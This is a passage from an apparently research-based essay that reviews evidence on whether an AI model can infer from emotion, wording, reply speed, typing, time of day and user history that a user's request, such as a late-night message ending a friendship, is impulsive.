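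| Speech model | Speakers' own ratings | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Transcript models | Speakers' own ratings | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| Human observers | Speakers' own ratings | −0.18 | 0.35 |

In the arousal column, agreement with observers falls from 0.48 to 0.11 without the voice, which makes sense if people convey agitation mostly through how they sound. Even with the voice, agreement with the speakers' own ratings is close to zero. Human observers did no better, so the low agreement isn't due only to the models. Further training on actors' ratings of their own emotions raised the best transcript model's arousal score to only 0.13.

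Agreement was much better on a set of acted conversations, where the speech model reached 0.53 for arousal. But those speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were partly judging as observers. A builder who validates a detector on acted data would greatly overestimate how well it works.

Valence was much easier to predict from passages rated as personally significant to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate each passage's significance from 1 to 5. For passages rated 5, agreement on valence reached about 0.8 in the unacted monologues and 0.7 in the acted conversations. For monologue passages rated 1, it was near zero. The researchers reviewed only a tenth of the model's ratings, so the exact figures could shift. A message about ending a ten-year friendship would surely rate high, so a system could probably tell how unpleasant the sender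 feels. The researchers didn't repeat the analysis for arousal because its estimates were already too unreliable.

All the evidence above comes from speech and its transcripts, and people may type differently from how they talk. The evidence closest to chat comes from a companion agent called PAIR, and it also suggests that arousal is harder to infer than valence. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), the agent estimated people's feelings from their written accounts of everyday events. Its arousal estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.236. When each scale was split into high and low, kappa was 0.54 for valence and 0.15 for arousal, and moving the cutoff never raised the arousal kappa above 0.21. In a further test, *PAIR* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 for valence and again finds arousal harder to estimate. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play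 companions, used self-reports for all its emotional measurements, on the grounds that text expresses emotional states only weakly.

Text may be somewhat more informative than this suggests. People may be bad at rating their own arousal, in which case part of the disagreement comes from errors in their ratings. The category of emotion also gives some information about arousal, since an angry person is usually more aroused than a sad one. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the newer models estimated the intensity of negative emotion better than human observers did, although their typical error was still about a quarter of the scale. However, intensity is different from arousal, since a person can feel overwhelming grief with very low arousal.

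These points don't help much with the 1:40 message. Knowing that angry people are generally agitated doesn't show which of two angry people is more agitated. If agitation is the sign of a rash request, the assistant needs to detect the aspect of emotion that text shows least.

### From being upset to acting rashly

It is also far from clear that agitation is the right sign. For *Contexts of urgency may go beyond emotion*, Elliott, John and colleagues (2024) recruited two samples of 600 and 588 undergraduates and asked how rashly they tend to behave in general and when upset, very excited, short of sleep or hungry. Removing careless and incomplete responses left 402 people in each sample. The questionnaire, the Contexts of Impulsive Behaviors, has the same four items for every context. One of them, "I will often say things that I later regret", is close to what an impulsive request means here.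 Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores mean rasher behavior.

| Context | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Upset | 2.70 | 2.65 |
| Tired | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| Hungry | 2.32 | 2.26 |
| In general | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| Excited | 2.02 | 1.99 |

People reported the most rashness when upset, so emotion matters to some extent. But reported rashness didn't rise with arousal. Excitement, a high-arousal state, ranked last, below even "in general", while tiredness, usually a low-arousal state, ranked second. The wording may explain some of this, because two of the four items mention making matters worse or feeling worse, which fits a bad mood better than a good one. Still, a system that flagged people for high arousal alone would flag excited people, who report being no rasher than usual.

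If being upset is what matters, text is a slightly better guide, because it shows valence better than arousal. That doesn't help with the nurse, who is as upset with her friend as the other user is. The differences between contexts are also small, at 0.10 to 0.28 standard deviations for each step down the table, so the scores overlap a great deal. Being upset adds about 0.6 of a point to the general score, but the average stays below the middle of the scale. A system that treated every upset user as impulsive would be wrong about many of them.

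People who reported acting rashly in one context also tended to report it in the others, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.70. Elliott and colleagues suggest that such people have fragile self-control, which emotion, fatigue and hunger can all overwhelm, though they didn't measure self-control directly. They also cite several laboratory studies in which people prone to rash acts under emotion did not react more strongly to stress than others, either in their own ratings or physiologically. If that holds outside the laboratory, the people most likely to regret a message aren't necessarily those who feel or sound angriest.

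The study relied on students' recall of how they usually behave, which may exaggerate the link, since a message sent in anger and regretted the next day is easier to remember than an angry evening when nothing happened. It also didn't follow anyone through an actual decision, so it can't provide the probability that a particular request is impulsive given that the person making it is upset, which is the number a builder would most want.

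Estimating emotion from text may reveal little about whether a request is impulsive. Suppose that felt agitation correlates with impulsiveness at 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. If a text-based estimate correlates with felt agitation at 0.236, as PAIR's did, and carries no other information about impulsiveness, its correlation with impulsiveness is the product of the two, or about 0.07. That accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in impulsiveness between requests. The same calculation for valence, where the estimate correlates with the feeling at 0.68, gives about 0.20, or 4% of the variation. Both calculations assume that text reveals impulsiveness only by revealing feelings. This is probably too pessimistic, because someone who has weighed a decision may write about it differently whatever their mood.

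## Reading deliberation from wording and speed

A person who has weighed a decision might state their reasons, mention alternatives, hedge with words like "maybe", use causal words such as "because" and insight words such as "realise", write more, or take longer to reply. For example, someone who writes "I thought about just seeing her less, but we've tried that twice" has considered another option.

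The 19-word message sent at 1:40 a.m. has almost none of these cues. It includes something like a reason ("Ten years of this") but no alternatives, hedges or causal words. An assistant that relied on these cues would conclude that the user hadn't thought about it, which would be wrong in the nurse's case.

### Counting words and asking a judge

The older way to score such cues is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists use widely, has lists of words for categories such as insight, causation and negative emotion, and reports the percentage of a text's words in each category. This takes little computation and gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't account for what a sentence means. "I know she did it because she hates me" has one insight word and one causal word out of nine, or 11% each, and a furious person could write it in seconds.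 "My sister and I talked it over every week for four months" scores zero on both, though it describes far more deliberation.

A language model can take meaning into account if someone gives it a definition and asks for a judgment. Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) did this in *REALTALK* with messages that ten young Americans exchanged in pairs over about three weeks. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that reflective language is "characterized by self-observation, perspective-taking, and intentionality". By this definition, speakers are reflective when they describe their own thoughts or feelings, acknowledge how things look to someone else, or explain why they are doing something. The model read the conversation so far and answered "True" or "False" to whether the latest message was reflective.

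In the prompt's two examples, a speaker who admits to getting defensive about feedback and attributes it to wanting to do well counts as reflective. A speaker who says "I did what I thought was best for the project" does not, because they report a decision without examining their motives or its effect on others.

This definition covers whether someone voices self-awareness, which is different from whether they have weighed a decision. "I feel like screaming because she humiliated me" describes an emotion and its cause, so it would probably count as reflective. "I've decided to end it" probably wouldn't, however long the decision took. Lee and colleagues wanted to compare the emotional intelligence of people and chatbots, and the definition suits that purpose better than it suits ours.

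Reflective messages were also rare, making up 3% to 14% of what each person wrote in a given conversation. One participant's rate was 10% with one partner and 3% with another. So a lack of reflective language is normal even between people who are getting to know each other, and it should barely change an assistant's estimate of whether a request is considered. Suppose, for illustration, that 14% of considered requests contain such language and only 3% of impulsive ones do. Finding it would multiply the odds that a request is considered by almost 5 (14/3), while not finding it would multiply the odds that the request is impulsive by only 1.13 (97/86). On those numbers, a builder could count signs of reflection somewhat in a message's favour but shouldn't penalise a message that lacks them.

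### Do reflective people use different words?

Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, tested the word categories more directly. They asked 473 adults in the UK and US to think aloud in writing about two dilemmas, using at least 150 words for each. In one, a friend who ignored requests to help with a birthday dinner sends alarming reviews of the restaurant three hours before the meal. In the other, an online doctor warns against a drug that the participant's own doctor has prescribed.

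Participants then answered four questions that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. One asks how long a rising tide will take to cover three rungs of a rope ladder hanging from a ship. It never will, because the ship rises too. Each person's reflection score was the number of correct answers, which averaged 1.44. Weatherhead and colleagues then used LIWC to check whether higher scorers had chosen different words.

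| What LIWC counted | Change per extra correct answer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-emotion words | +0.057 percentage points | 0.9% |
| Risk words | +0.082 points | 2.4% |
| Insight words | No clear link | 0.1% |
| Moral words | No clear link | 0.1% |
| Causal words | No clear link | 0.1% |
| Hedging words | No clear link | 0.3% |
| Words marking contrasts | −0.186 points | 1.7% |
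| "Should", "would", "could" | −0.216 points | 1.9% |
| Total words | +13.5 words | 2.3% |

The cues a builder would most likely use were poor signs of reflection. Insight, causal and hedging words had no clear link with it, and higher scorers used fewer words that mark contrasts or alternatives. Of the usual cues, only length went in the expected direction. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that higher scorers had already decided which source to trust, so they had less need to weigh alternatives in writing. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, so it needs its own test. If it is right, people can write bluntly because they have finished thinking, as the nurse does.

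The links that did appear are far too small for judging one message. Someone who answered all four questions correctly would be expected to use 0.23 percentage points more negative-emotion words than someone who got none right, or about one extra word in every 440. For risk words, the difference is about one in 300. One word makes up more than 5% of a 19-word message, so a single chance word choice far outweighs either difference. If we took two participants at random and guessed that the one who used more risk words had the higher reflection score, we'd be right about 55% of the time, assuming both measures were roughly normally distributed.

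Even these small links may not be reliable. The negative-emotion result (p = 0.036) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing the four categories the researchers predicted would matter. The risk result is statistically stronger, but both dilemmas were about hazards (food poisoning and liver damage), and there is no reason to expect talk of risk in a message about a friendship. None of these links appeared with an older set of trick questions, which many participants had seen before.

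The score also measures how readily a person generally overrides a first impression, not how they reached a particular request. The nurse and the user who has just quarrelled could have identical scores, and could even be the same woman in different years.

The content of the answers was more strongly related to reflection than their vocabulary was. Weatherhead and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-5-nano, label each answer for features such as concern for fairness. Each extra correct answer raised the odds of fairness or loyalty reasoning by about a third, although moral words had shown no link. This suggests that a model can detect reasoning that word counts miss. But no human checked the labels, and on some outcomes, people got credit only for reaching a particular decision. In the drug dilemma, one measure counted participants as reflective only if they chose to take the drug,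 although the researchers concede that waiting to check was just as defensible. Some clinicians make a similar mistake when they judge a patient's capacity by whether the patient agrees with them.

One label marked strong negative language about the unhelpful friend. Higher scorers used such language more often, and the odds rose by 29% with each correct answer. A system that treated hostility towards a friend as a sign of not thinking would have been wrong more often than right in this sample.

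Work on forecasting gives more encouraging evidence that text can be informative. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate users of a prediction website who had explained their forecasts. The accurate group wrote longer explanations (69 words and punctuation marks on average, against 47), expressed more uncertainty and used less emotional language. Classifiers could tell which group a forecaster belonged to about 70% of the time, but they used all of that person's explanations, typically several, and forecasting skill isn't the same as reflection. In the dilemmas, hedging had no link with reflection, and more emotional language went with more reflection, so a builder can't assume that a cue from geopolitical forecasts will work for messages about a friend.

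### What a quick reply can mean

Speed is not necessarily a better cue to deliberation than wording. Deliberation takes time, but people also choose slowly when they are torn between options and quickly when they strongly prefer one. Many psychologists have inferred that people chose intuitively if they chose fast, when a fast choice may instead reflect a strong preference.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed how this can mislead. In one of their datasets, 41 people made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. A standard formula gives the value today of a delayed payment:

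value today = amount / (1 + *k* × days of delay)

Here *k* measures impatience. Suppose people choose between $25 now and $40 in 60 days. Someone with a *k* of 0.01 values the later $40 at 40/1.6 = $25, so they are torn and will probably take a while to decide. A very patient person, with a *k* of 0.002, values it at about $36 and quickly decides to wait. A very impatient person, with a *k* of 0.05, values it at $10 and quickly takes the $25. Since both of them decide quickly, speed alone doesn't show which one is impatient.

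The results fitted this pattern. Impulsive people were slower when they chose to wait, and patient people were slower when they chose the immediate money. Among offers that favoured the $25, immediate choices were faster on average (1.15 seconds against 1.26), but the difference disappeared once Krajbich and colleagues controlled for how strongly each person preferred one option, so it doesn't show that taking the money is impulsive.

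Changing the payoffs also reversed the relationship between speed and giving. In a game where 175 people decided how much money to share with their group, the faster half gave less than the slower half when sharing paid badly (14% versus 38%) and more when it paid well (70% versus 58%). Changing the payoffs can't make generosity intuitive in one version and calculated in the other, so speed must have reflected something else.

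Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, reached a similar conclusion from seven studies. People took longest over decisions that were neither very selfish nor very cooperative. Making people feel more conflicted slowed them down, but encouraging them to rely on intuition did not change how conflicted they felt. Rand's view carries some weight because he had co-written the best-known study linking fast decisions to intuitive generosity, the one whose game Krajbich and colleagues adapted.

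Now apply this to the message. Suppose the assistant asks, "Send it now, or wait until morning?" In a simple model of choice, a person's leaning builds up at a steady rate until it reaches some threshold, and then they answer:

time to answer = threshold / strength of preference

Suppose a user answers once their leaning reaches 12 units. The nurse made up her mind months ago and strongly prefers to send the message, so her leaning builds at 6 units a second and she answers "Now" in 2 seconds. The user who has just quarrelled also answers in 2 seconds, because they are furious and strongly prefer to send it. A third user has agonised over the same decision for months and is still torn, so their leaning builds at half a unit a second and they take 24 seconds to answer "now".

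The numbers are invented, but any rule based on speed will have the same trouble with these three people. If the assistant treats answers within 5 seconds as impulsive, it correctly flags the user who has quarrelled, wrongly flags the nurse, and misses the third user, who may well feel differently by morning. The nurse answers quickly because she did nearly all her deliberating in the months before the assistant started timing her.

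Response times can still be informative. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) argue that the critique by Krajbich and colleagues applies to a narrower set of studies than it appears to. In a controlled experiment, researchers can give people two versions of a problem, only one of which has a stereotype that conflicts with the statistics. People take about five seconds longer on that version even when they go with the stereotype, which suggests that they noticed the conflict. In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) found that people also answered trick questions faster when the questions were changed to make the tempting answer correct.

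Both results depend on comparison with a matched version of the problem, which an assistant doesn't have. It sees one request from one person and can't know how long she would have taken if the decision had been easier. Raw speed is a poor guide even on the trick questions. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, found only a weak correlation between how long 391 people spent on the questions and whether they answered correctly.

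In ordinary chat, any signal in the timing would also be hard to detect because people delay replies for unrelated reasons. In the conversations that Lee and colleagues collected, the median gap before a reply was 2.2 minutes, but the mean was 21 minutes and the longest gap was nearly 28 hours. Someone who answers after 20 minutes may have been thinking about the reply or putting a child to bed.

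### Typing as a signal

A keystroke log could give a more detailed record than the time between messages. It would show pauses, deletions and rewrites, including any harsher or kinder versions the user typed and then removed. An assistant normally receives only the finished text, so a developer would have to log keystrokes in the app, which raises legal questions.

Some writing tools already interpret such logs. *IRIS* (2026), a system that helps writers look back on how they wrote a document, uses simple rules that treat a long pause before a burst of text as planning, fast typing as drafting, and more than three deletions in a segment as reviewing. These rules are reasonable for somebody writing an essay at a desk, but if the nurse stops halfway through her message, she may be planning the next sentence or responding to a patient's bell.

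In *Combining heavy-tailed keystroke dynamics with eye tracking reveals temporal flexibility*, Dinc, Kieser and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to see what people did when they stopped typing. They recorded 131,718 intervals between keystrokes as 55 students wrote answers to six physics problems. During the shortest pauses, students spent 84% of the time looking at the answer they were typing. In pauses of more than about 17 seconds, that fell to 23%, and they spent 51% of the time looking at the problem's diagram. So the longest pauses often involved taking in information, though the researchers caution that pauses of the same length can reflect different mental states.

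Pausing also had no consistent relationship with students' scores. On one problem, students with relatively few long pauses scored higher (a correlation of 0.40). On another they scored lower, though that could be chance, and across all six problems there was no significant link. If the meaning of a pause changes between two physics problems, it probably also changes between an essay and a message to a friend.

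*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) compared people's typing with their own reports of what they were doing. Sixteen engineers spent 40 minutes writing a short story. When they got stuck, they chose which of six activities they were doing, such as generating ideas or evaluating the text, which gave 152 reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted these reports better from the text plus a summary of the typing than from the text alone. It also beat a conventional classifier given only the typing logs.

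That is some evidence that typing adds information, but the test was generous because the model's instructions described the typical behaviour for each activity, and the researchers had derived those descriptions from the same 152 reports they used to test it. The pauses also don't support the idea that a longer pause means more weighing. The median pause was 76 seconds before people reported being stuck on setting goals and only 12 seconds before they reported being stuck on evaluating, the activity closest to weighing what they had written. Since the editor prompted people after 10 seconds of inactivity, the shorter pauses may partly reflect when the prompt appeared.

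The typing studies closest to this problem infer what a writer is doing at the keyboard. None tests whether the person had weighed a decision beforehand or would stand by it afterwards.

### What chat does to the cues

Much of the evidence on wording comes from people who were asked to write out their thinking or justify a conclusion. Someone making a request is doing neither. If they have already decided, they can leave out their reasons, just as a person ordering a taxi to the airport doesn't explain why they chose to emigrate. The assistant then sees the decision but none of the deliberation that led to it.

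People also have less reason to explain themselves to software than to a friend, who might be hurt by a curt order or want to know the whole story. An assistant will usually act on "Send it now". Users who treat it as a tool will tend to write commands, and a system that takes commands as a sign of thoughtlessness will flag these users repeatedly. This habit probably varies a lot between people, so a brief message may reveal more about how someone uses the assistant than about how they reached the decision.

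The words may not be the user's own, either. Someone can ask another model to turn "I want her out of my life" into four balanced paragraphs that consider her side and explain why a clean break is kinder. A word counter or a model judge would then be scoring the other model's prose. Keystroke logs could help show that the user pasted the text, and *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) proposes using typing rhythm to tell composed text from copied text. But the paper also cites work showing that people can forge keystroke timing convincingly. And pasting isn't evidence of haste, because the nurse might paste a message she has been revising in her notes since spring.

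Users can also learn to add wording that gets requests approved, just as they can learn to answer "yes" when asked whether they have thought about it. In the earlier illustration, signs of reflection raised the odds that a user had thought a request through by a factor of almost 5. If half of all users add "I've thought about this for months" whether or not it is true, that factor falls to about 1.1.

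An angry user can give many sincere reasons without having reflected on them. Someone who has just quarrelled with a friend of ten years could type a long list of real grievances, such as forgotten birthdays, a loan or a remark at a wedding, and use "because" and "I realise" throughout. Some dialogue agents ask users to explain themselves to encourage reflection. This might make the user think again, but a long, fluent answer would be poor evidence that they had. The list would be more informative if the assistant could tell which grievances had come up before the quarrel.

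## Using the time of day and the user's history

An assistant usually has the time of day as well as the words of a request, and it may have a record of what the user has said and done before. Users can't change either of these as easily as they can add "I've thought about this for months" to a message.

The time of day is weak evidence about any single request. The user's history can be much better evidence, because it may show that the user had a wish before their current mood began, but only if the system has kept the relevant parts.

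### An early rule based on the hour

In October 2008, Gmail began offering an optional feature called Mail Goggles, which made users solve a few simple maths problems after clicking "send". By default it was active only late at night at weekends, but users could change the hours. Perlow (2008) introduced it in *Stop sending mail you later regret* with examples of messages he shouldn't have sent, including a late-night email telling his ex-girlfriend that they should get back together.

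The default settings would have let the message about the friendship through at 1:40 on a Wednesday. On a Saturday, the nurse and the user who has just quarrelled would both have had to solve arithmetic problems, and both would probably have passed. Arithmetic may stop people who are drunk or exhausted, but solving it doesn't show that someone has thought a decision through.

Mail Goggles had one advantage over a rule that an assistant applies to everybody, because it let users decide whether and when they were unreliable. The nurse could have left it off, or set it for the mornings after her shifts.

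By March 2009, Mail Goggles was being described on Gmail's blog as "slightly ridiculous". That month, Leggett (2009) announced Undo Send in *New in Labs*. Undo Send gives people a few seconds to take back a message at any hour, so it doesn't need to guess anyone's state. Google dropped Mail Goggles in 2012. Many users had found it more annoying than helpful, according to Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly (2022) in *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter*.

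### What sleep loss does to judgment

A rule like this assumes that people judge worse late at night. Two processes might cause this, and *Hemispheric efficiency during the day* describes them as separate. Pressure to sleep builds with every hour awake, and the body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours that is highest in the early evening and lowest in the early morning. Someone who got up at seven and is still awake at 1:40 a.m. is under strong pressure to sleep and nearing the low point of the cycle.

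Researchers have measured the effect of sleep loss on self-control mostly with two simple tasks. In one, people press a button for most letters but hold back when they see an X. In the other, they cancel a response they have begun. Choong, Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control*, pooled 24 studies with 712 healthy adults. *The new science of sleep* gives pooled figures for mood. Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations.

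| What sleep loss affected | Pooled effect (*g*) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a response | −0.475 | 22 samples |
| Cancelling a response | −0.482 | 8 samples |
| Positive mood | −0.94 | 25 studies |
| Negative mood | +0.45 | 55 studies |
| Anxiety | +0.39 | 34 studies |

The effects on self-control are moderate. If scores are normally distributed, a *g* of −0.475 means that a randomly chosen sleep-deprived person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 63% of the time. The true effect may be somewhat smaller. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished cut the figure for cancelling a response to −0.355, and 17 of the 24 studies weren't randomised. Most of the 24 studies also kept people awake or cut their sleep far more than an ordinary late evening does.

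The largest effect in the table is the loss of good feelings. A tired user may therefore sound joyless without being especially angry, and a system that treats low valence as a sign of trouble would also flag tiredness.

The evidence on decisions is less consistent. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of 25 studies, found worse decision-making in 16 of them. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 37 male students made riskier choices in a dice game after 36 hours awake. They still used positive feedback normally but got worse at using negative feedback.

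*Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making* (Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite. Thirteen people stayed awake for 39 hours and played a game every two hours in which each pump of a balloon earned more imaginary money but could burst the balloon. They took the most risk around midday on the first day, before they had lost any sleep, and the least after 29.5 hours awake. This makes it hard to claim that night-time choices are generally reckless, though with so few players and no real money at stake, it doesn't show that they are cautious.

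Milder sleep loss, which most late-night users have, may affect choices less. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback are resistant to two nights of experimental sleep restriction* found no change in any of the three tendencies in its title, and warns that journals in this young field probably favour positive results. *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction* compared teenagers who slept about six hours with others who slept about nine, and found little difference in the risks they took. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* found only three small studies of whether tired people are more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later.

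Sleep loss may also make choices more erratic without pushing them in one direction. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) reanalysed earlier data and found that tired people responded less to how much each option was worth and chose more randomly. If that applies to messages, a tired user might fail to send a message they should send as easily as they might send one they shouldn't.

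None of these experiments tested whether people regretted an email, and holding back a button press for the letter X is very different from deciding not to end a friendship. *The Mind After Midnight* proposes, as a hypothesis to guide research, that being awake at night disturbs behaviour in general through changes in mood, reward and self-control. It also points out that people are often awake because of insomnia, alcohol or stress, which can themselves affect decisions. So even if people do turn out to regret late-night messages more often, the hour may not be the cause.

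### What people ask about at night

People might also use assistants for different things at night. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding business and school accounts. Classifiers gave each conversation a topic, such as "Relationships", and an intent, such as getting advice, and the researchers ranked the topics by how common they were at each hour. "Religion and Philosophy" rose in rank during the night and stayed higher until dawn. The researchers call this "the introspective night" and describe it as a shift towards "internal reflection".

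The study shows that the mix of topics changes with the time of day, not that people reflect more at night, so it gives no reason to count the late hour in the nurse's favour. The topic of a request doesn't show how much thought went into it, since someone can ask on a whim whether life has any point, or spend months choosing a boiler. The classifiers had no label for how carefully a user had thought. According to Microsoft's own account of the research (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025), the system took topic and intent from a summary of each conversation, which would have lost much of the wording that might have shown deliberation.

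A topic's rank can also rise when fewer conversations are about it. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations at 2 p.m., including 60 about education, 50 about travel and 30 about philosophy. At 2 a.m. there are 200, including 5 about education, 4 about travel and 15 about philosophy. Philosophy has risen from third to first among these three topics, although the number of conversations about it has halved.

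Different people may also be awake at different hours. *Depression alters the circadian pattern of online activity* found that Twitter users with depression were active at different hours from a random sample of users, and used more words linked to self-reflection and rumination. The average conversation could therefore be more thoughtful at 3 a.m. simply because different people are talking, even if no individual becomes more thoughtful at that hour.

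The same caution applies to studies of wording by the hour. Dzogang, Lightman and Cristianini (2018), in *Diurnal variations of psychometric indicators in Twitter content*, sampled British tweets every hour for four years and found that language associated with analytical thinking starts to peak at 5 or 6 a.m. Wang, Lightman and Cristianini (2024), in *Diurnal patterns in Twitter sentiment in Italy and United Kingdom are correlated*, found that emotional wording followed similar daily patterns in the two countries during the 2020 lockdowns. The similarity fits a biological rhythm, but shared routines could also explain it. Neither study shows that the same person is more careful at 6 a.m. than at midnight.

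The time of day is useful only if it adds something that the topic doesn't already show. Topics change over the day, and that matters if base rates vary by topic, but an assistant can see that a message is about a friendship without knowing the time.

### Whose night it is

The time of a message is also a poor measure of how tired the sender is, because an assistant can't tell from it how long the sender has been awake or where they are in their body clock's daily cycle. If the nurse got up at four in the afternoon, she has been awake for less than ten hours at 1:40 a.m., while the user who has just quarrelled may have been up for nearly 19 hours, since seven in the morning. But night workers' body clocks often stay partly on daytime hours, so the nurse may be close to her daily low point in alertness even though she slept recently.

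Time zones create further errors. Servers often record times in a single standard zone, and a builder who forgets to convert them will apply the night-time rule to people at lunch. Converting them isn't always enough. If someone flew from London to Tokyo yesterday, their phone may show 10 a.m. while their body clock is still at about 1 a.m.

Sleep researchers often leave such people out. Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of regular night work or rotating shifts, and anyone who had recently crossed more than two time zones. That makes sense if you want to isolate the body clock, but the results then don't cover people like the nurse, for whom a night-time rule will be wrong.

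People also differ in when they are at their best. *Age-Related Changes in Sleep and Circadian Rhythms* describes a "synchrony effect": people do better on many tasks, including tests of self-control, at their preferred time of day. Young adults who prefer evenings often improve as the day goes on, while older adults who prefer mornings get markedly worse. A late hour could therefore be a bad sign for one user and nearly neutral for another.

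It isn't clear how far this extends. *Chronotype, circadian rhythm, and psychiatric disorders* concludes that current evidence can't settle how such preferences relate to mental performance, and *Eyewitness identification performance is not affected by time-of-day optimality* found no sign of the effect in witnesses picking a suspect from a line-up. *Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making* tested whether morning and evening people cheat at different times. It found no such pattern when people classified themselves by questionnaire. It did find one in a much smaller group whose body clocks the researchers had estimated from gene activity, but no assistant will have that information.

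However, an assistant can learn when a particular person is usually active. ChatGPT already uses typical hours of activity as one signal for estimating whether a user is under 18. If the nurse often writes between one and three in the morning, 1:40 is an ordinary time for her. For someone who has never written after eleven, it's at least unusual. The hour is therefore a somewhat better signal, but only when compared with the person's own history.

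### Comparing users with themselves

The same approach works for tone. Suppose an emotion detector scores anger from 0 to 100 and gives the message about the friendship a 70. Any fixed cutoff will treat the nurse and the other user alike. A personal baseline asks how unusual the score is for the person who wrote them:

deviation = (tonight's score − the user's average) / the user's standard deviation

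If the nurse is always blunt and her scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, her message is only 1 standard deviation above her normal. If the other user's scores average 30 with the same spread, their message is 4 standard deviations above normal. Comparing each user with their own average also removes some of the detector's consistent errors. If the detector always scores the nurse's clipped sentences as angry, that error raises both her average and tonight's score, so it mostly cancels out.

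Sleep research offers some support for comparing people with themselves. *Effects of Total and Partial Sleep Deprivation on Reflection Impulsivity and Risk-Taking* (2020) measured how much information people gathered before making a decision, which is closer to reflectiveness than pressing buttons. On average, 42 people gathered less after five nights with five hours of sleep each, but 32 others showed no such change after a whole night without sleep. When the researchers accounted for each person's rested performance, they found in both experiments that people who normally gathered a lot of information relied on less when short of sleep. The second group's overall average had not shown this change.

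Some of that pattern may be a statistical artefact. People who score unusually high on one occasion tend to score closer to average on the next, even if nothing has happened in between. The same problem affects an assistant's baseline for each user, especially when it is based on only a few messages.

A baseline also shows only that a message is unusual. If the nurse normally writes gently, her message will stand out as much as the other user's, because people rarely end ten-year friendships. Her message should be compared with ones from similar occasions, such as other messages about people she is angry with, but she may never have written one to the assistant.

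New users have no baseline at all. A builder can start with the average for all users and move towards the personal average as messages accumulate:

estimated baseline = (*n* × user's average + *k* × average for all users) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of messages the user has sent, and *k* sets how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from the general average. Suppose *k* is 10 and the average user scores 30 for anger. After two messages averaging 60, the nurse's estimated baseline is only 35, so tonight's message, which scores 70, is 3.5 standard deviations above it. After 90 messages averaging 60, her baseline is 57, and the same message is only 1.3 standard deviations above it. So a blunt writer will get the most false alarms in her first weeks, when she is also deciding whether the assistant is worth using. People who share an account, switch off memory or delete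 their chats may never build up enough history for an accurate baseline.

### A wish that lasts for weeks

Evidence that, before tonight, she already wanted to end the friendship would help the nurse most. Feelings usually pass quickly. *Twitter, time and emotions* describes research by Fan and colleagues, who looked at people's tweets in the hours around a post such as "I feel angry" and found that the emotion lasted about an hour and a half. If a user has expressed the same wish in March, May and July, a single mood is a poor explanation.

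Several moods could still explain it, since someone who quarrels with a friend every month may want to end the friendship each time and feel differently by the next morning. The assistant would have to look at what happened between the quarrels to tell this user from the nurse. A message on a quiet Sunday asking how to end a friendship kindly is better evidence of a considered decision than five angry messages, because anger doesn't explain the Sunday message.

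Past reversals are informative too. If a user has often asked the assistant to draft an apology for the previous night's message, the assistant has reason to take more care with the next one. But there will usually be few cases to judge from. A user who regretted 3 of their last 10 angry messages has an observed regret rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The record also depends on what users disclose, so someone who mentions regrets to the assistant will look rasher than someone who keeps quiet. And a high rate describes the user's past behavior, so it shouldn't outweigh evidence about the current request.

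A newer type of system tries to connect scattered evidence of this kind. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model record what people did on their computers, group related observations, and infer the motives behind them. Repeating this over many days lets the system separate recurring patterns from those tied to one setting. In principle, it could link the nurse's April question about kind endings to a cancelled holiday in June.

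On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the system's inferences as much deeper than those of an earlier method (1.17 against −0.37) and as fairly accurate (1.30, against 1.72 for the earlier method). But the inferences depend heavily on which observations the model groups together. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, juggling administrative tasks suggests overcommitment when grouped with volunteering for more work, but procrastination when grouped with unfinished priorities. A model could similarly interpret the cancelled holiday as a step in a long decision or as an earlier fit of temper. Twelve people tried an agent built on the method, but it observed most of them for days rather than months, which is too short to test it on decisions like the nurse's.

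### Memories of a user who keeps changing their mind

Some users go back and forth on a decision. Suppose someone told the assistant in March that the friendship was over, wrote happily about a reunion in April, ended it again in June and made up in July. If this person sent the 1:40 message, their history shows that they have wanted to end the friendship more than once and changed their mind each time, but the assistant can't tell from it whether they will change it this time.

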